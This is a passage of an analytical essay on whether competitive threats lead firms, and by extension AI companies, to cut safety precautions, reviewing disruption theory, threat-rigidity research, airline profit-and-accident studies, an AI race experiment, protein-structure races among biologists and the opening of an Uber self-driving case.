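Seven cases, including Salesforce, the accounting program QuickBooks and Amazon, met all four elements. Given how often each element appeared, four or five cases would have met all four by chance if the elements were unrelated, so seven is weak evidence that they tend to occur together.

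Overshooting was the element that failed most often. Computer animation replaced hand drawing because hand drawing was too expensive, not because its quality exceeded what audiences needed. When King and Baatartogtokh asked a medical expert whether surgery had overshot patients' needs before endoscopy, which lets doctors operate through small openings, the expert asked whether that would mean "too little risk of death".

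The other elements failed for more varied reasons. Local butchers had used much the same tools for decades before large meatpacking companies replaced them, so there was no improving product to disrupt. Before 1978, regulation stopped US airlines from competing on price, so they could not respond to cheaper rivals. Credit scoring, which Christensen and Raynor listed as a disruption of business lending, helped lenders do what they already did.

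King and Baatartogtokh thought more ordinary causes explained many of the incumbents' troubles. In at least 40% of the cases, large-scale operation had become more profitable, which left room for fewer firms, old or new. In at least 30%, a new opportunity such as the internet drew in so many start-ups that some were bound to find a better business model than the few incumbents, although most start-ups failed. Some incumbents also had old obligations, such as American steel companies, which could no longer afford the pensions and health care promised to their workers once foreign steel arrived.

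### Objections to the count

Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School defended Christensen in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of replies. He counted more than 40 earlier articles that test or challenge the theory, and argued that this refuted King and Baatartogtokh's complaint that scholars had rarely tested it. He added that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries.

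The complaint about the number of elements does not help Christensen much, because requiring five or six elements instead of four could not have increased the number of cases that met them all. The small number of experts is a more serious problem. Unless many of them covered several cases each, most verdicts rested on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh also counted an element as present if any expert on the case saw it, so more experts could have added matches but not removed any. With three or four experts per case, the total would probably have been higher than seven.

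Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made more specific criticisms in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. The theory is about well-run firms that keep improving their products, so he would discard the 24 cases without such firms instead of counting them against the theory. He would also ignore overshooting, because a firm can serve its current customers perfectly and still lose to a newcomer. Finally, he objected that floundering is a weak test. Christensen's theory is about firms that fail, which Gans takes to mean that they do not recover, and a firm can flounder just by losing market share for a few years.

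More cases would qualify without the overshooting requirement, but a stricter definition of failure would exclude firms such as Seagate. If floundering still counts as failure, the totals in the table imply only that incumbents floundered in between 24 and 48 of Gans's 53 suitable cases (45% to 91%). With his stricter definition, the figure could be much lower.

In a comment under Gans's article, one of the study's two authors replied that overshooting cannot be a side issue, because Christensen uses it to explain why incumbents leave part of the market open. The same author defended the looser test of failure because a large company can lose one market and survive in others. Gans accepts that Christensen's cases do not, as a whole, support the full theory. He and the study's authors disagree mainly about whether a narrower theory would do better.

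Lepore also objected that no evidence could count against the theory. Slate (2014) summarises her argument: under the theory, an established company that does not disrupt itself will fail, and if it fails, that must be because it did not disrupt itself. She pointed to Christensen's 2007 prediction that the iPhone would not succeed and to the Disruptive Growth Fund, an investment fund based on his ideas, which soon collapsed.

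Christensen replied in an interview that his later work had dealt with all of Lepore's criticisms of his book. Lepore had argued that US Steel was a poor example of a disrupted firm because it was the country's largest steelmaker. According to Business Insider's *Clayton Christensen*, he answered that the company now made only high-quality sheet steel and that cheaper producers had driven it out of everything else. This fits his theory, in which incumbents retreat towards their most demanding customers, but it also means that a company can be disrupted in his sense and remain the largest in its industry. He also said that he had mistaken the iPhone for a better phone when it was really a disruptive competitor to the laptop. Electronic Design noted that he did not discuss disk drives in the interview.

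In Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, Raynor defended such changes by describing the theory as a work in progress that its supporters constantly question and refine. Revising a theory after a failed prediction is reasonable if the new version makes predictions that could also fail. Christensen explained the iPhone's success after the fact, so his explanation gives a manager little help with the next new product. Slate's writer was not wholly convinced by Lepore either, and observed that she chose her counterexamples as selectively as Christensen chose his examples.

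### How likely a threatened firm is to lose

The 9% figure describes only the 77 cases, which Christensen and Raynor chose to illustrate disruption, so it is not the chance that a new rival will disrupt a given company. Brent Goldfarb of the University of Maryland, who has worked with King, told the Robert H. Smith School of Business that the two seem to have picked industries in which incumbents lost to newcomers. If so, the cases leave out most of the threats that came to nothing, and the share of all new rivals that cause a full disruption is probably well below 9%.

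The 62% of cases in which incumbents floundered is more relevant to AI executives, who mostly use "disruption" in the loose sense. An executive whose company loses a third of its customers will not care whether its product had first overshot their needs. The way Christensen and Raynor chose their cases inflates this figure too, but it still shows that serious losses to newcomers are much more common than the complete process in Christensen's theory. The rarity of strict disruption therefore does not mean that an AI company has little to fear from competitors.

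Knowing in advance which threats are real is harder, even for experts on disruption. In 1995 Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that disk-drive makers were repeating their old mistake by ignoring the 1.8-inch drive. A marketing executive at one of those companies disagreed, and they replied that he was making the error they had described. The executive turned out to be right. By 2015, according to King and Baatartogtokh, nobody made 1.8-inch drives, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominated the industry. Christensen and Raynor also predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-rays and similar imaging, but hospitals still use ultrasound mainly for special purposes such as prenatal care.

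Taking a threat seriously also does not ensure that a company will survive it. In 30 of the 77 cases, the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded successfully. Kodak, which was not among the 77, asked Christensen for advice on digital cameras and followed a plan that he praised. According to King, Kodak led the North American market for digital cameras for a time, with a 28% share, but still went bankrupt. The cameras earned little because their owners did not have to keep buying film, and Kodak still had large obligations from its old business. Its competitor Fujifilm used its knowledge of chemicals to make other products, such as coatings for flat screens, and prospered. King concludes that managers should work out what winning a market would be worth before they fight for it.

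Christensen's influence may have made managers more inclined to fight. King complains that the theory leads to advising incumbents always to compete with new entrants for market share, whatever that costs. Slate suggests that established companies may sometimes harm themselves more by overreacting to a threat than by underreacting. Neither King, Slate, nor the studies of disk drives and the 77 cases measured how frightened managers were. The studies compare what happened to firms with what the theory predicts, so they cannot show whether managers who expected to be disrupted behaved differently from those who did not, or whether either group skipped safety tests.

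## Newspapers and airlines: what companies under threat change

Full disruption in Christensen's sense is rare, but newcomers hurt established firms enough that managers often have reason to fear them. Some researchers predict that frightened managers cling to familiar procedures, which could keep a safety test in place, while others predict that they take risks, which could lead them to drop the test.

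### Two opposed predictions

The organisational researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton introduced threat-rigidity theory in 1981. They argued that when an organisation is under threat, its leaders consider less information and make more of the decisions themselves, and everyone falls back on what they already know how to do. This may work well against a familiar threat, such as an ordinary recession, but badly against a new one.

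Two other theories predict more risk-taking. Prospect theory, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people tend to avoid risks when they expect gains and seek them when they expect losses. Many people who would refuse to bet a sure gain of $500 on a coin toss will accept one to escape a sure loss of $500. The behavioural theory of the firm holds that managers judge results against a target, often based on the firm's own past, and take more risks when they fall short of it. In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) argue that the predictions conflict mainly because managers can see a shortfall in different ways. If they think they can close the gap, they may take risks to do so, but if they think the firm might not survive, they may become cautious.

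Threat-rigidity research also stresses a different part of a threat, the loss of control, while prospect theory stresses the expected loss. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* measured the two separately and found that threats had the effects earlier work had predicted, but opportunities did not. A company may therefore become more rigid in some ways and more reckless in others.

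Most evidence for threat rigidity came from case studies until Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024) tested it experimentally in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*. They gave 150 Americans six business scenarios, three presented as threats and three as opportunities, and asked whether the company should innovate. Participants chose to innovate in 65% of the threats and 72% of the opportunities. In a second experiment with new participants, the figures were 58% and 77%. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be among executives.

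Participants also saw standing still as the riskier choice more often when they faced a threat (34% of cases) than when they faced an opportunity (26%). Zürn and colleagues use this to partly reconcile threat rigidity with prospect theory, since refusing to change can also be risky. This doesn't help much with safety tests, however. A company that skips its usual test both breaks a habit and takes a risk, so the theories still make conflicting predictions about whether a threat makes this more likely.

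Threat-rigidity theory is popular but less well established than its age suggests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that scholars had often ignored the theory's assumptions and had done little to develop it. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that firms respond to a new technology actively and inventively, and rejects the usual view that they cling to a doomed one.

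### Eight newspapers and the internet

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) suggested that a threat can make a company change and resist change at once. Gilbert conducted 62 interviews in a study of how eight newspapers at four companies responded to the internet. He distinguished two kinds of inertia. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what a company spends money on, and routine rigidity is a failure to change the procedures that use the money.

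He coded how managers perceived the internet on a single scale from threat to opportunity. At the threat end, managers expected a loss and doubted they could control it. He then compared these perceptions with how much each newspaper spent on its online business and how it ran that business.

When newspaper managers saw the internet as a threat, they put money into it. But senior managers also made more of the decisions, the online staff ran fewer experiments, and the newspapers relied more on their old procedures. A newspaper in this position might double its website's budget and still use the site mainly to republish the printed paper.

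In Gilbert's account, a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient to free up money, but it made the old procedures harder to change. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* explains his remedy, which was to put the new business in a separate unit. The parent company would stay worried enough to keep funding the unit, while the unit's managers could treat the internet as an opportunity.

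Eight newspapers are a small sample from one industry. Interviews also make it hard to tell whether managers spent money because they felt threatened or spoke of a threat to justify the spending.

### Booksellers and mobile operators

In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tried to replicate Gilbert's findings with German booksellers and European mobile phone operators. Some of these companies did not behave as he would have predicted. The researchers concluded that his single scale combined two separate beliefs that managers held, one about whether the change would bring a gain or a loss and the other about how much control they had.

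Managers who expected an imminent loss released money only if they felt moderately in control. This seems plausible, since a bookseller has little reason to spend money fighting online shops if he thinks they are unbeatable, and little reason to hurry if he feels fully in control. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, the company could become more rigid in both its spending and its procedures, because the lack of new money helped keep the old procedures in place.

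Managers who expected a gain also released money, provided they considered the change especially important and felt strongly in control of it. This contradicts Gilbert's claim that a sense of threat is necessary to release money. It also makes heavy spending poor evidence of fear. Meta's expensive hiring of AI researchers in 2025 might have come from fear, but a confident company that expected to profit from AI could have done the same.

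The replication supported Gilbert's advice about separate units, though for a somewhat different reason. Staff in a separate unit developed their own identity and a sense of freedom, which made them feel more in control and more hopeful about the new business. At an AI company, such a unit might escape the parent company's safety reviews along with its other procedures, a drawback that neither study examined.

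### Airline profits and accidents

None of these studies measured safety. Safety is easier to study at US airlines, because they must disclose their finances and the government records their accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to see whether they had more accidents after less profitable years. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits.

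Rose modelled accidents as rare random events, with

expected accidents = flights × exp(a + b × margin + other factors).

The other factors included the average length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of its flights that were international, whether it operated in Alaska, and the year. Her basic estimate of b was −0.969. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher than another's would therefore have about 7% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million flights instead of 3.42 at the rates of the early 1980s. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.537, and is not quite statistically different from zero at the 5% level.

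The link became stronger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself over time. This makes it unlikely that the main explanation is good management making some airlines both profitable and safe. The table shows these within-airline estimates by airline size. An incident is a hazard, such as a near collision, that stops short of an accident. The incident figures cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986.

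| Airline's average flights per year | Accidents after a margin 1 point higher | Incidents after a margin 1 point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 2.7% fewer | 4–8% fewer |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 1.8% fewer | 2–3% fewer |
| Over 225,000 | No clear effect | 0.7–1.4% more |

The accident data are too sparse to show that the effect differs by airline size, but the incident data do show a difference. Incidents are a less reliable measure, because airlines self-report some of them and a careful airline may report more. Rose points out that if struggling airlines hide incidents, the link for small and medium-sized airlines would look weaker than it is.

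She suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US safety regulator, may supervise them more closely. If supervision is the reason, that matters for AI companies because their safety steps are mostly voluntary and so easier to cut when money is short.

Rose did not have good data on maintenance, training or other safety spending, so she could not show which precautions the airlines reduced. She also could not tell why they reduced them. An airline may have lacked the cash for maintenance, or cared less about its long-term reputation. If it was close to bankruptcy, its owners may have taken more risks because they had little left to lose. An airline can be in any of these situations without fearing a particular rival.

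*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI developers, cites Rose's study when it discusses how low profits affect the care a company takes. According to the paper, financial weakness and the wish to gain a market advantage would probably either both reduce a developer's care or both increase it.

### Fuel prices and new competitors

A company's profits depend partly on its own decisions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of profits on safety. Fuel prices, by contrast, are largely outside an airline's control, and fuel makes up 20–30% of its operating costs. Stamolampros (2022), in *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*, found that US airlines as a whole had worse safety records when fuel prices, short-term interest rates or stock market volatility rose.

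He then tested whether managers had cut back on safety or worried employees had made more mistakes. He used health and safety violations as a sign of managers' decisions, and employees' online reviews of their airlines as a sign of their mood. The results favoured the first explanation. Both measures are indirect, and violations may also reflect how often inspectors visit, but violations are better evidence than accident counts that companies dropped precautions.

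Disruption means losing business to a rival, so the deregulation of US airlines in 1978 is a closer parallel than expensive fuel, which hurts every airline at once. Deregulation let airlines compete on price and opened the market to newcomers. If fear of rivals generally made airlines cut safety, accidents should then have become more common. Rose found no such increase through 1986. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), using a longer series in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, reported that accidents per flight had been increasing since 1978. They attributed this to the industry growing faster than its safety improved, rather than to fear. Neither result shows whether airline managers felt threatened, but the lack of an early increase suggests that a sudden rise in competition need not quickly make a tightly regulated industry less safe.

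### Close to the target

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University used the behavioural theory of the firm to reconsider the link between profit and safety, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk* (2012). He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, when they had 915 accidents. Instead of measuring how profitable an airline was, as Rose had, Madsen measured how far its results were from its financial target, which depended on its recent performance.

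Airlines were most likely to have an accident when they were close to their profitability targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 incidents. He doubted that managers consciously cut safety to reach a target, but thought that people take risks to achieve goals without realising it.

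The two studies disagree about airlines in serious financial trouble. Suppose an airline's margin falls to −10% from its usual 5%, which is also its target. Rose's basic estimate implies about 16% more accidents the next year, while Madsen's result implies fewer than in a normal year.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each study modeled the relationship between profit and accidents. Rose assumed that accidents consistently rise or fall with profit. If accidents actually peak near the profit target, such a model can miss the peak. It will show safety improving with profit if most of the data come from years above the target, and worsening if most come from years below it. BYU News notes that earlier studies had found both results. But the studies also cover different airlines and periods, so the peak may not have existed in Rose's data.

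Rose's finding has more support from other research. Raghavan and Rhoades also found that safety and profitability rose together, and Stamolampros cites a study that found something similar using airlines' bond ratings. Madsen's explanation fits more airlines but rests on one study. Rose and Madsen agree that financial circumstances can affect safety even when a crash would be very costly to the company, though the effects on an already low risk were small.

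Madsen expects the same pattern in other industries, such as nuclear power and mining. If it also holds for AI, a company that believes one successful launch would put it ahead might take more risk than one that is hopelessly behind. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader with a close rival takes the fewest precautions. But AI companies that lose money by design presumably set targets for users, revenue or rankings, and a study of airline profits can't show which of these targets would affect how much risk they take.

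### What happens to a safety review

An AI company's safety review is a routine in which staff run a set of tests before a release and someone then approves the release. Threat-rigidity theory makes contradictory predictions about this routine. People who fall back on habit will keep the review, but if authority moves upwards, senior managers may overrule the reviewers, as reportedly happened at Google before it released its chatbot Bard in 2023.

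The newspaper studies don't show which of these predictions is right. The newspapers Gilbert studied kept procedures that served their main business, so senior managers had little reason to overrule those procedures. A safety review can delay the product that managers think will save the company, which gives them a reason to interfere. Habit may also protect a new review less, because engineers who spent years releasing software without one might go back to doing so under pressure.

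Keeping a review unchanged can also be unsafe. A company could release a new version of its model that can also run programs and send emails, but still test only whether it gives dangerous answers to questions, leaving the new risks untested.

George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, suggest how both predictions could come true at once. They argue that managers who are unsure how to interpret a change around them may separate symbolic actions from substantive ones. For example, an AI company could hold its usual review and publish the usual report, but fix the release date beforehand so that the findings could not change it. The argument is theoretical, and it concerns organisations' legitimacy, not safety.

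Who makes the decision may matter as much as how frightened the company is. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* describes a study of what airlines did after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with above-average safety records, the less profitable ones increased their aircraft sales by 55% afterward, and the more profitable ones by 29%. Among airlines with worse records, the less profitable were 50% more likely to sell. They tended to replace the aircraft with models they considered more reliable.

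This finding and Rose's can both be true, because an airline can choose its aircraft carefully and still neglect maintenance. Senior managers choose the aircraft and know that another crash could ruin the company. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that they may even be making up for cost cuts elsewhere that they suspect have made the airline less safe. The study looked only at decisions after an accident, when the danger was obvious and the press was watching. Before a release, an AI company's senior managers may see the danger from a rival much more clearly than the danger from their own model.

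Finding out which prediction holds at a particular company requires knowing who approved releases before the threat appeared, who approved them afterward, and whether reviewers could still delay them. A review held on schedule is weak evidence of safety if the launch date was already fixed.

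## A laboratory race and a race among biologists: what measurement shows

The newspaper and airline studies relate what companies did to the pressure they were under, but they don't record a rival's move and the company's response. An online experiment recorded both, although its players were volunteers competing for a few pounds. A study of structural biologists covers professionals in a real race, in a field where a public database scores the quality of every result.

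### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of strangers to play rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns more points. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 point that round, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If the choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then sees the other's choice and how far both have moved.

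The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further wins 100 points, worth £2, and tied players get 50 each.

A player who chose Unsafe and wins or ties may lose all the points earned in the race. Losers don't face this risk. The maximum chance of this "setback" is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's actual chance is that maximum multiplied by the share of their choices that were Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time has a 30% chance of a setback.

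The table shows what a player can expect to earn if both players pick one option and never change it.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Suppose each player makes one choice for the whole race. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, so the motive for cutting safety is temptation. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival's choice is better, so a player who cuts safety does so out of fear that the rival will. But real players can change their choice between rounds, which makes temptation a possible motive again. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice carries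 a 6.7% risk of a setback and yields about 103 points on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The game therefore can't cleanly separate the two motives.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results, and both predictions failed.

The first was that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. From the second round on, they chose it 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The second was that a player's general taste for risk would predict Unsafe choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

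Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing that players had not behaved as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is barely significant in a simple comparison, and not significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex. The 10% group played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with about a third in the other two groups. Even if the whole difference is real, raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 10% to 60% or more reduced Unsafe choices by only about eight percentage points.

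The remaining results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Such analyses are more likely to pick up chance patterns, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

In regressions on 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The coefficient is 0.607 in the fullest version (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The estimated effect is larger for a player who had just chosen Unsafe, and would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

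The effect is weaker in the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The coefficient falls to 0.282, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. But this check may be too strict, because two players who copied each other's Unsafe choices from the start would look like a reckless pair.

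Copying can also have several motives. A player may match an Unsafe rival out of fear of losing, in retaliation, or because the rival's higher pay in the last round showed that Unsafe was profitable. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their coefficients are associations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, as the paper's title claims, is weaker than the evidence for copying. In the fullest regression, players were less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were, with a coefficient of −0.296 per step (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions that assume the same effect in every situation, players who were ahead chose Unsafe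 slightly more often, though not significantly so.

The −0.296 also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding the regression's interaction terms gives the effect in the other three situations. The right-hand column shows the corresponding effects from the registered type of regression. A negative number means that players chose Unsafe more when they were further behind, as the title claims.

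| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead, fullest regression | Same effect, registered type of regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | −0.286 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.106 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 0.170 | 0.063 |
| Both Unsafe | 0.205 | 0.297 |

The title's claim holds clearly only in the first row. The estimates are reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper gives no standard errors for these sums, and some may not differ from zero.

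The second row matters most for the title's claim. A player loses ground only in a round where the rival chooses Unsafe and the player chooses Safe. Right after such a round, the size of the gap made little difference to what the player did next. If players were afraid of falling behind, they seem to have reacted to the rival's latest move rather than to the size of the gap.

Fernández Domingos and Han also note that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. A player can win only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so we can't infer anything about the players' psychology from this pattern. The same rule may explain the reversed sign in the simpler regressions, because people who like choosing Unsafe get ahead by doing so and then keep choosing it.

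This experiment adds little support for the claim, but the claim could still be true of races in general. In earlier contest experiments that the paper cites, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win.

### What the game leaves out

The experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's behaviour, but not how much competition increased unsafe choices. Every player had a rival, so we don't know how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one, as some surely would have for the extra pay.

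The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI system would fall on other people. The experiment did not test how this difference affects caution. It could make a company less careful than these players, or it could make the company's managers more careful, since many people who would gamble £2 of their own would not risk someone else's life.

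Losing was also harmless, and sometimes an advantage. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies. The copier stays half a step behind and loses, but with a maximum risk of 90%, it earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, while the winner can expect only 11.8. Losing would harm a company that expects a rival to destroy it, so such a company might take more risk than these players did.

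To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population whose members imitate successful strategies. At a maximum risk of 60%, the most successful strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, while at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy. The simulation matched the players' behaviour best when its members imitated successful strategies only slightly more often than unsuccessful ones. It shows that copying the rival can succeed, but it is weak evidence that the players copied for that reason.

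### The race to publish protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied a race with real careers at stake. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other scientists design drugs. The first team to publish a protein's structure gets most of the credit. A biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it, and builds a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals and more careful modelling take longer but give a more accurate structure.

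Journals require biologists to upload each protein structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database calculates or checks several measures of quality, including how much detail the X-ray data reveal and how well the model fits data that the biologist set aside, so a team cannot make rushed work look better than it is. AI safety testing has no equivalent measures. Hill and Stein combined three of these quality measures into one index, and measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to uploading the structure. They analysed 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

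Competition was harder to measure. The database shows when two teams were working on the same protein at the same time, which happened in about 8% of projects at ordinary laboratories. But biologists keep their work secret, so they respond to the rivals they expect, who may not exist. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each protein's potential, defined as how often other scientists would probably cite its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Races were 3.8 percentage points more likely for high-potential proteins, from a base of about 6%.

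Ordinary laboratories finished high-potential proteins (90th percentile) about two and a half months sooner than low-potential ones (10th percentile), an 11% reduction in time. The structures of the high-potential proteins were 0.7 standard deviations worse. The same scientist did worse work on high-potential proteins than on others, so careless scientists choosing the most prestigious proteins cannot be the main explanation.

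### Scientists with less reason to race

To test whether the gap in quality arose because important proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each protein, which affects its difficulty. The gap shrank by only about a tenth. They then compared ordinary laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% at other laboratories, so they have less reason to fear that someone will publish first.

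On low-potential proteins, structural-genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of similar quality. On high-potential ones, the structural-genomics groups spent somewhat longer than usual, and the quality of their work fell less than that of ordinary laboratories. If hidden difficulty affects both equally, the remaining difference is the effect of competition. By this estimate, competition made ordinary laboratories finish high-potential proteins more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of their work by 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a lower bound, since the structural-genomics groups may compete a little too.

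The structural-genomics groups were also over a year faster on average, mostly because they rarely wrote a paper to accompany a structure, and their work was not lower in quality as a result.

The most direct comparison gives less support to the idea that racing harms quality. Projects that turned out to be in a race took about five months less than others, but their quality was not measurably lower. Hill and Stein attribute the lack of a measurable quality difference to noise, because many scientists in a race did not know it, while others feared a rival who didn't exist. They therefore compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with those of other species. This comparison suggested that the extra competition shortened projects by about two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations.

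That estimate is valid only if human proteins have no other feature that lowers quality. Taken literally, it would also mean that going from no chance of a race to certainty of one lowers quality by seven standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Hill and Stein warn that their data contain no change that large. The comparison with structural-genomics groups is more convincing.

### Hurrying without dropping many checks

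Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and randomly assigned them to read either that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing or that this was very unlikely. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those with a probable rival said they would finish in 11 months on average, compared with 17 months for the others.

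The two groups differed much less in the checks they said they would make before submitting a paper, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing their computer code. An index of six such checks was 3.4% lower for those with a probable rival. The reduction was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiments and running extra ones. Researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, mostly answered the same way.

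This is the clearest evidence in the study that believing in a rival causes the hurry, because rivals were assigned at random. But the situation was hypothetical, only about a tenth of the biologists replied, and few scientists like to admit that they would skip a check, so their real behaviour may be worse. If their answers are accurate, biologists with a rival would cut the time by a third and keep nearly all their checks.

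### Exaggerated fears

Biologists who worry about losing these races seem to worry too much. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists and compared their beliefs with the record.

| | What biologists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, after a paper is submitted | 27% | 3% |
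| Chance of still publishing after losing the race | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The loser of a race still receives about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. So the biologists were wrong about both the chance of losing and the penalty for it. Hill and Stein suggest that better information might ease the worry. In the worked example of two firms testing AI systems, overestimating the value of being first was enough to make both cut their tests. The survey shows that experienced professionals can make this kind of mistake about their own field, though it did not measure whether the most pessimistic biologists did the worst work.

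### Seen and unseen rivals

Unlike the laboratory game, the biologists' data include a comparison group that did the same work with less reason to race. But only the game shows how people respond when they see a rival take a risk. Together they make it more plausible that racing can lower the quality of professional work and that people tend to match a rival's risk-taking, which are two steps in the common claim about AI companies.

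AI companies face both kinds of rival. They can see when a competitor releases a model, but usually not how thoroughly it tested the model first. A company that assumes the worst about a competitor's testing would be like the biologists, hurrying because of something that may not be happening. Publishing reliable evidence of careful testing might help in that case. It would help less if the competitor really was cutting its tests, since the players in the game copied Unsafe choices they could see.

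Neither study involved a safety test that protects the public, and a poor protein structure is easier to fix than many accidents. Later teams often solved the same proteins again, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But an improved version took about three years to appear on average, and repeating a structure costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, and racing probably didn't cause all of them.

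In the early days of structural biology, a voluntary rule prevented some of this waste. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and other teams would usually leave that protein alone, so the first team could take its time over the model. The community had to enforce the rule itself, which became too difficult as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and biologists began to keep their projects secret.

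## Uber's self-driving cars, 2015 to 2018

Uber raced to build self-driving cars and tested them on public roads, where one killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The harm was more serious than in structural biology, where racing mostly wasted money. The Uber case is unusually well documented because a lawsuit revealed what the company's chief executive had thought of his main rival, and a federal agency investigated how the company ran its tests.

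### What Travis Kalanick feared

Uber connects passengers with drivers who use their own cars. In 2015 it set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) to build self-driving cars. Google had been working on them since 2009, in a project that later became its sister company Waymo.

In August 2016 Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive, said that if Uber was not at least tied for first in self-driving cars, the leader would launch a far cheaper or better ride service, and "then Uber is no longer a thing" (Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*). He had made similar comments before, according to Fortune (2016).

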